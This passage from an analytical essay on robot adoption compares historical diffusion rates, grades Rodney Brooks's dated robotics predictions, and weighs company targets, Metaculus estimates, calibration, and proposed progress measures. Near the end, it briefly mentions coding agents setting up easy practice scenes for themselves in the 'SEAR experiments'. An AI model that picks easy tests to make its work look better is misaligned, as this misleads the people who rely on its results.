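The gap was longer when the machine had to see and decide more for itself. The Unimate only had to repeat its movements, HelpMate had to find its way along corridors, and a driverless car has to predict what other drivers and pedestrians will do. Three cases are too few to prove a rule, and the machines also differed in price and danger. But we would expect this pattern if a lack of intelligence caused much of the delay.

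Some hardware has also spread faster than Brooks's account of adoption suggests. The Roomba, the first commercial robot vacuum cleaner, went on sale in 2002. *World Robotics 2003* counted just over 50,000 vacuum and lawn-mowing robots in use at the end of 2002, so sales that year can't have been much higher. In 2025 manufacturers made 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners.

That is a roughly 660-fold rise in 23 years, or a doubling about every two and a half years. The latest doubling time is three and a half years, so growth has slowed as the market has become larger. Growth in robot vacuums has therefore been fast for decades but not exponential. Denain and Rivière likewise describe the trends for wheeled robots and drones as slightly sub-exponential.

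War can speed up adoption much more, as it did for small drones in Ukraine. Brooks mentions the V-2 rocket, which the German military first used in September 1944 and launched 3,172 times with warheads over the next eight months. His example of fast peacetime growth, the Falcon 9 rocket, was unusual because SpaceX was its own customer for about half the launches and didn't have to wait for others to want them.

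In these cases either the buyer could accept failures or the maker didn't have to find a buyer. A robot vacuum that gets stuck under a sofa is a nuisance, and an army expects to lose drones. But a taxi that makes a bad mistake can kill someone and, as Cruise found, end the service. General-purpose robots could therefore spread quickly in warehouses and on farms but take much longer to reach nurseries and hospitals.

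### Whether the past is a fair guide

All these machines were built before AI could do much research or control a robot in an unfamiliar place. If a lack of intelligence caused most past delays, robotics will progress faster than its history suggests. The delays had several causes, and capable AI would affect them differently.

| Delay | Main cause | Effect of capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| About 35 years from driverless demonstration to service | Cars couldn't handle unusual situations | Probably much shorter |
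| Arms' plateau, 1990–2010 | Recessions, a full Japanese market and few suitable jobs | Shorter if robots could do more jobs |
| Fall in sales in 2009 | Financial crisis | Little |
| Closure of Cruise | An injury and poor disclosure of problems | Fewer accidents, but the same need for trust |
| Twenty years before Microsoft adopted Linux | Established business habits | Uncertain |

The plateau in factory arms is the hardest to interpret. Recessions explain the sudden falls, but not why sales took twenty years to rise by half while robots became much better value. One likely reason is that the robot accounts for only about a third of the cost of a robot system, as Jurkat and colleagues note. The rest goes on computers, software and surrounding equipment. If a robot could see the parts it handles and understand an instruction, the factory would need less programming and fewer devices to hold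 every part in the right place. The robot could also do many jobs that a 1990s arm couldn't.

Teleoperation seems to separate the limits of hardware from those of intelligence, because a human operator supplies the intelligence. Remote manipulators have existed since the late 1940s, yet they remained rare outside special uses such as nuclear work and surgery. Inadequate hardware could explain this, but so could weak demand. A teleoperated robot normally saves no labour, since it needs its own operator, so few companies had a reason to buy one even if the hardware was good enough.

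Proof of safety takes time even if the AI is excellent. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95 per cent sure that a driverless car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles. If the true rate were exactly one, the chance of driving m miles without a death would be:

P = e^(−m / 100,000,000)

This chance falls to 5 per cent at about 300 million miles, so the cars have to drive that far without a death. If each car drives 50,000 miles a year, 100 cars need 60 years and 4,000 cars need 18 months. A major change to the software could mean starting again. Better AI would make the cars safer, but it wouldn't reduce the distance required unless the regulator accepted simulated miles or evidence from less serious accidents.

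The calculation also shows why progress can speed up once a large fleet exists. A small fleet may take decades to collect evidence that a large one can collect in a year or two. Early driverless cars may therefore have progressed slowly in large part because their fleets were small, and the maker of a household robot that sold in large numbers could collect the evidence it needed much sooner.

Robotics could also advance more slowly than it has in the past, because engineers automated the easiest jobs first, such as welding identical car bodies and cleaning flat floors. The remaining jobs involve more variety, more contact with people and less tolerance for mistakes. General AI would have to overcome that extra difficulty before robotics could advance faster than it used to.

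Past growth rates give a rough idea of how much this question matters. The table shows when annual production of humanoids would reach ten million if manufacturers make about 54,000 in 2026 and production then grows at the average rate of each of three earlier successes.

| Earlier case | Average growth per year | Ten million humanoids a year by |
|---|---|---|
| Factory arms, 1961–1990 | 48% | 2039 |
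| Falcon 9 total launches over eight years | 38% | 2042 |
| Robot vacuums, 2002–2025 | About 33% | 2044 |

Denain and Rivière think that five to ten million humanoids a year is plausible by the end of 2030 if a demand shock comes in 2027. The machines in the table don't rule this out, because none of them could replace most manual workers, and humanoid output is now growing much faster than theirs did on average. But such growth would need robots that are already useful enough to cause the shock. Without such robots, even the dates in the table may be too early, because the table includes only three successes and leaves out machines that never found many buyers.

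## How forecasts about robots have fared

The record of earlier predictions, like the growth of earlier machines, is a guide to the next few years. Most predictions about robots are hard to grade because they give no date or don't define the event. One exception is the set of dated predictions about driverless cars, robots and AI, and spaceflight that Brooks published on 1 January 2018. He promised to check them every year until 2050. Robot makers have also set targets, and users of the forecasting website Metaculus have put dates and probabilities on many robot milestones.

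### How Brooks made his predictions

In his 2018 post, Brooks dated each event in one of three ways:

- **No earlier than** a given year: the event won't happen before then.
- **By** a given year: the event will have happened by then.
- **Not in my lifetime**: the event won't happen before 2050.

A few predictions have both a "no earlier than" and a "by" date, which together form a window.

He chose the dates partly by how far each technology had already come. He considered anything not yet shown in a laboratory very far off, even if physics allowed it, and a prototype still a long way from use. He thought a technology might arrive fairly soon if people already used versions of it at scale and the rest was gradual improvement. Electric cars were comparatively easy, in his view, because their makers could reuse a century of work on brakes, seats and steering.

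He also warned that adoption takes longer than people expect, himself included. Engineers had defined IPv6, a new addressing system for the internet, by 1996, and the old system was running out of addresses. He would have predicted with his method that everyone would use IPv6 by about 2010, but 99 per cent of internet traffic still used the old system in 2014.

By Brooks's rule, Physical Intelligence's success with household tasks in 2025 should bring useful home robots closer, because a laboratory has now demonstrated some of what these robots need to do. But he has kept the dates he forecast in 2018 for dexterous hands.

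### What he got right and what he missed

In January 2026, Brooks judged that his predictions had held up well but were "a little too optimistic" overall. In mid-2026, he graded seven more, two of them about robots, which left 19 open. The table shows the main robot predictions.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | State in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot carrying a parcel from a van into a house | No earlier than 2025 | None seen |
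| Such robots in use | No earlier than 2028 | Brooks counts it as right |
| Robot that gives old people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | Brooks counts it as right |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any American home | No earlier than 2026 | None seen |
| The same as an expensive product, then an affordable one | No earlier than 2030 and 2035 | Open |
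| Dexterous hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 | Open |
| Robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |

Brooks marked the two 2028 predictions as correct roughly 18 months early because he had seen no real progress towards either. Both grades will probably hold, but they remain forecasts until 2028.

His most impressive success concerned AI in general. He predicted that a widely recognised "next big thing" beyond the deep learning of the time would emerge between 2023 and 2027, built on research that already existed. Language models fitted that description in 2023, though he admits he had no idea it would be them.

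He also says he nearly made the mistake of predicting when the price of bitcoin would fall to $200. A bitcoin cost more than $12,000 in late 2017, which seemed insane to him, but he left the prediction out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrencies.

The rise in Falcon 9 launches surprised him most. It was his largest underestimate of the pace of change, but it doesn't count against his score because a scorecard can only include events the forecaster thought to predict.

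### Why a good score can mislead

A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than 2028" is wrong only if it happens before 2028, so it is right even if the event never happens. Someone who knew nothing about robots but doubted every new technology could therefore score very well with such predictions. A prediction that something will happen "by" a date is wrong if it happens later or never. Among Brooks's robot predictions, only the one about dexterous hands has a "by" date, and he added "I hope" to it.

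His "by" dates in other fields have been less accurate. He expected tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, but both companies offering them have paused their flights. He expected two American companies to have launched people into orbit by 2022, but the second, Boeing, did so in 2024. He also expected a major city to close a large area to human drivers by 2031, but now thinks this is unlikely.

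Brooks's early dates were still informative, because other people were promising much earlier ones. SpaceX planned to land cargo on Mars by 2022. Brooks doubled the company's waiting time and said the landing would happen no earlier than 2026, but even that date was too optimistic as an estimate of when it would happen.

He seems to treat his "no earlier than" dates for robots as estimates too. He writes that his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots are "in real danger" because no laboratory has demonstrated the ability, although a late arrival can't make such a date wrong. He also says that robots for elder care will arrive much later than 2028. These dates have held up as limits but were too early as estimates of when the robots would arrive.

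Brooks also grades his own forecasts, and some of the grades depend on definitions. Since early 2025 his grading has allowed for technologies that seem to arrive earlier than he predicted but aren't what companies had promised. His main example is Waymo's taxis, which still need human help.

Brooks predicted that 50 large American cities wouldn't have driverless taxis before 2028. He now counts taxis with remote helpers as driverless, which makes it easier for the prediction to fail. He still expects to be right, because Waymo would have to grow from ten cities to 50 in 2027. But he also predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. If taxis with remote helpers count there too, Waymo's service in San Francisco seems to have proved him wrong years early. The service doesn't perfectly match his description,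 though, since he recalls a recent ride that left him somewhere other than his house.

The 2018 post gives 2022 as the earliest date for a first, restricted driverless taxi service, but the 2026 tables give 2021. Brooks also runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in people doubting humanoid robots.

Brooks's newest robot prediction will be harder to grade because it doesn't list tasks or success rates. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he expects the dexterity of robots in use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He has since written that it may improve markedly in that time and still be pathetic, so he and a robot maker could look at the same hand in 2036 and both claim to have been right.

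### What companies promised

Company targets are often easier to check, because they include a number. The table compares several with what had happened by October 2026.

| Target or forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Agility: 10,000 humanoids a year at its RoboFab plant | 150 to 500 a year in early 2026 |
| Bank of America: 90,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2026 | About 38,000 in nine months |
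| Tesla: 20,000 humanoids a week by about the end of 2027 | Production has begun, with no published count |
| Tesla: deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
| A humanoid company's chief executive: robots in 10 per cent of American homes by 2030 | Not yet due |
| Jensen Huang, March 2025: general-purpose humanoids are a "few-years-away problem" | No exact date |

Tesla began making its Optimus humanoid on a high-volume line in California in October 2026. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wants to make 20,000 a week, or about a million a year, by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). He was less definite on a call with investors, where he expected it to take "probably at least a year, maybe a little longer", according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Reverses After-Hours Gains As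 Tesla Cuts Full-Year Capex Guidance*. He said production would follow an S-curve, rising slowly and unevenly at first.

Tesla has not published a price or the number of robots it has made (Infobae, *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus*, 2026). *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) reports that Tesla is still changing parts of the design to make the robot safe and durable, and that much AI work remains before Optimus is useful for open-ended tasks. Musk expects to solve these problems around the end of 2027. Tesla would therefore be making a million robots a year at about the time it delivers the first one to another company.

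Musk's other companies have often missed their dates. SpaceX announced the Falcon Heavy rocket in 2011 and expected to fly it in 2013, but it still hadn't flown when Brooks wrote his 2018 post. But the number of Falcon 9 launches per year later grew faster than Brooks had thought possible. This record is a good reason to doubt Tesla's dates, but a weaker reason to expect slow growth once its robot works.

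Agility's output is at most 5 per cent of its target, which had no deadline. Its technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, told the Wall Street Journal in December 2025 that the company was still trying to work out how to make a humanoid "that does useful work". Low output may therefore be due as much to a lack of suitable jobs as to trouble with manufacturing.

Counts of robots at work are less reliable. Sacra's *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba*, an investor research report, lists 40 of Figure's newest humanoids at a BMW plant and over 1,000 Optimus robots in Tesla's own factories. It also says such deployments depend on remote operators, so the counts don't measure how much work the robots do by themselves.

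The forecast for American homes is the least plausible. The United States has roughly 130 million households, so putting a robot in 10 per cent of them would take about 13 million robots. Denain and Rivière think factories worldwide could plausibly make 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, but only after a demand shock. Huang's remark can hardly be proved wrong, because he didn't say how many years "a few" is or what a general-purpose humanoid must be able to do.

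### What experts and forecasters expect

Expert panels have been vague about robots too. In 2016 a panel for AI100, a long-term study of AI at Stanford University, saw signs that the slow growth of home robots would change within fifteen years. AI100's *Home Robots 2030 (Annotated)* bases this partly on cheap phone chips, which were more powerful than supercomputers from less than ten years earlier. Cheap processors did arrive, and factories now make tens of millions of robot vacuums a year. But robots that do general housework are still rare, and the panel didn't specify which kind of growth it meant.

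Metaculus asks more precise questions and combines its users' answers. Denain and Rivière released a series of robotics questions with the site in April 2026. The table shows the estimates on Metaculus in mid-October 2026.

| Question | Estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| When can robots on sale build IKEA furniture on their own? | November 2029 | 32 |
| When can robots on sale build a personal computer on their own? | February 2030 | 23 |
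| When can general-purpose robots build a small house on their own? | August 2032 | 16 |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing before 2031? | 60% | 21 |
| Will an army deploy 5,000 four-legged robots in a conflict zone before 2031? | 40% | 62 |
| What share of the world's precision reducers will Chinese companies ship by the end of 2030? | 67% | 11 |

These dates are much earlier than Brooks's view of robot hands would suggest. A robot that can build a computer has to push small connectors into place without breaking them, and the forecasters expect such a robot to be on sale within about three and a half years. But there are only a few forecasters, so one or two new ones could move an estimate by months.

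Forecasters' answers to older questions suggest that, like Brooks, they think physical care for people will take much longer than work with objects. In October 2025 they expected a reliable general household robot in August 2032, with a range from April 2029 to June 2038, but the forecast in Metaculus (2024) for a robot that can change a nappy was July 2041.

Some of the estimates are hard to reconcile with other forecasts. In Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), 23 forecasters estimated that 3.47 million humanoids would be sold for housework before 2031. Bank of America, according to Fortune (2026), expects yearly shipments for all uses to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030. If shipments grew by the same percentage each year, they would total about 2.4 million over those five years, which is fewer than the Metaculus forecasters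 expected for housework alone.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Some predictions about robots have also been too pessimistic. Holson thought his household tasks would take years, but Physical Intelligence completed most of them within months. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters about AI, wrote in 2026 that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. This finding is about AI in general, so it is more relevant to robot software than to gearboxes or factories.

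Several estimates on Metaculus have moved towards faster progress. In June 2026 the estimate for *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer?* was August 2030. By October it had moved six months earlier, to February 2030. The estimated probability that a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video will sell for under $20,000 before 2030 rose from 42 per cent in October 2025 to 74 per cent in July 2026.

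Forecasters are less confident about manufacturing dates. In October 2025 they gave Tesla an 18 per cent chance of being able to mass-produce humanoids by the end of 2027, and expected American consumers to be able to buy one in May 2029. Musk's latest schedule calls for Tesla to be making humanoids at a rate of a million a year around the end of 2027.

### Calibration

Calibration is how well a forecaster's stated probabilities match what happens. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. If she gives median dates, about half the events should happen before those dates.

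One outcome can't show whether a probability estimate was right. If Tesla mass-produces humanoids by the end of 2027, the 18 per cent estimate could still have been reasonable, because events with that probability happen nearly one time in five.

Even ten events tell us little. Suppose a forecaster gives ten independent events a 70 per cent chance each. The expected number that happen is 7, and the standard deviation, which measures the usual spread around that number, is:

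√(10 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 1.4

If a forecaster were perfectly calibrated, between 5 and 9 of the ten events would happen about 92 per cent of the time. But if the forecaster were much too confident and the real chance of each event were only 50 per cent, the total would still fall in that range about 62 per cent of the time, so ten results are often too few to tell the two forecasters apart.

Robot milestones provide even less evidence because they aren't independent. A much better general policy for controlling robots could bring the furniture, computer and small-house milestones forward together, while poor robot hands could delay all three. If all three arrived late, that might reflect a single mistake about hands.

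Brooks gives no probabilities, so nobody can measure his calibration directly. But if "no earlier than" means he is 90 per cent sure the event won't come sooner, about one in ten of the events should come before his date. If none did over a long list, his dates were too cautious for that level of confidence, and he could have made them later. Whether a perfect score is good therefore depends on how confident the forecaster claimed to be.

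### A test with humanoid production

Yearly production offers a simpler test, because the rival curves soon separate. Start with Denain and Rivière's estimate of 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If output doubles every six months, it quadruples every year, and in year y it is:

N = 16,000 × 4^(y − 2025)

If factories instead add 12,000 robots to their yearly output each year, it is:

N = 16,000 + 12,000 × (y − 2025)

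| Year | Doubling every six months | Adding 12,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| 2026 | 64,000 | 28,000 |
| 2027 | 256,000 | 40,000 |
| 2028 | 1 million | 52,000 |
| 2030 | 16 million | 76,000 |

Manufacturers had already shipped more than 28,000 by September 2026, so this linear forecast has failed. To match the exponential one, they would have to ship over 60 per cent more in the fourth quarter than in the third. If they only repeat the third quarter and reach 54,000, the doubling time will be about 6.8 months. That is close to six months, but one year of growth can't show whether the doubling time is constant. The 2025 figure is also uncertain, and it is Denain and Rivière's estimate of production, while the 2026 figure counts shipments and comes from another source. A total of 54,000 would be slightly more than four times the 2025 figure if that was 13,000, but only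 three times if it was 18,000.

The failure of the linear forecast doesn't rule out linear growth either, because the forecast assumed one particular increase, 12,000 a year. The count for 2027 will be more informative. If manufacturers ship 54,000 humanoids in 2026 and shipments grow by the same percentage again the next year, the 2027 total will be about 182,000. It will be 92,000 if they instead add another 38,000, the same increase as in 2026. Any total between the two would mean that growth was faster than linear but that the percentage growth rate had fallen.

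Tesla's target of making humanoids at a rate of a million a year at the end of 2027 would fit the exponential curve. A six-month doubling time gives about a million humanoids for 2028 as a whole, though a single factory would supply all of Tesla's.

### Why the count isn't enough

The total includes every humanoid, whether it works in a warehouse, dances in a shop or stands in a laboratory, so output could grow much faster than usefulness. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that Tesla intends to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots for an "Optimus Academy", where they will practise tasks and produce training data. The upper figure is more than the whole world made in 2025, so Tesla could keep the total growing exponentially for a while without selling any robots.

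The definition of a humanoid may also change. Brooks expects many future models to have wheels instead of legs, and some to have one arm, three arms or simple two-fingered grippers. He thinks companies will still call them humanoids. Such machines could be very useful, but if statisticians counted them as humanoids, reported humanoid output would jump even if companies built no more robots than before.

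Epoch AI uses more demanding tests in its 2026 assessment of what robots can do, judging each task by reliability, speed, cost and how well the robot adapts to new places and objects. By these standards, robots that mainly navigate, such as delivery and inspection robots, are already in commercial use, but robots are not in commercial use for most of the industrial and household tasks that it examined.

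### Measures that would separate the forecasts

Progress in robotics could be measured by the hours that robots work for paying customers without anyone steering them. This measure would exclude sales to laboratories, robots that collect training data, and work done by remote operators. Suppose 54,000 humanoids are in use and 5 per cent of them work unsupervised for 2,000 hours a year each. Together they work 5.4 million hours, the same as 2,700 full-time employees. If better software raised the share to 50 per cent, the hours would grow tenfold with the same number of robots.

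Operating hours can also correct impressions created by publicity. One of Brooks's older factory robots, a Sawyer with a single arm and no legs, had logged 35,236 hours when its owner shut it down in late 2025. That is 28 times as long as Figure's well-known humanoid worked in its BMW trial. The hours don't show how much supervision the Sawyer needed, so a full comparison would also have to count how often a person stepped in.

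If Brooks is right, the paid hours robots work in jobs that need dexterity will stay low into the 2030s, even if robot production rises. If robotics progresses quickly but physical steps limit it, these hours could multiply for several years before their annual growth rate falls.

To measure success in unfamiliar homes, an outside tester would choose the homes, and the company would have no chance to map them or practise there. The robot would get one attempt at each task. This would test what Brooks says no laboratory has demonstrated, and it would avoid the easy practice scenes that coding agents set up for themselves in the SEAR experiments.

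Such a test needs a fairly large number of homes. If a robot's true failure rate is f, its chance of succeeding in n homes in a row is (1 − f)^n. That chance falls below 5 per cent after 59 homes if the failure rate is 5 per cent, and after 299 homes if it is 1 per cent. A company whose robot succeeds in ten homes out of ten has therefore not ruled out a failure rate of 20 per cent, since a robot that fails that often would still succeed in all ten about one time in nine.

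**Cost per completed task.** This combines price, speed and reliability. Let H be the robot's cost per hour, n the number of attempts per hour, p the share that succeed, and F the cost of cleaning up after a failure:

cost per completed task = (H/n + (1 − p)F) / p

A hypothetical robot costs $4 an hour and makes ten attempts at a task each hour, and each failure costs $5. A person who earns $30 an hour and completes the same task 20 times an hour costs $1.50 per task.

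| Success rate | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|
| 80% | $1.75 |
| 95% | $0.68 |
| 99.5% | $0.43 |

At 80 per cent reliability, the robot costs more overall than the person, although its hourly cost is less than a seventh of the person's. At 95 per cent, it costs less than half as much as the person. A modest gain in reliability could therefore cause a sudden rise in demand that would have been hard to predict from the robot's price or the number in use.

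Useful robots could spread through warehouses and homes without speeding up their own production, so testing forecasts of an industrial explosion also requires counting the human hours that go into each new robot, including those in mines, parts factories and power stations. If those hours fell by half every year or two, robots would be doing more and more of the work in their own supply chain, and Binder's yearly doublings would become much more plausible.
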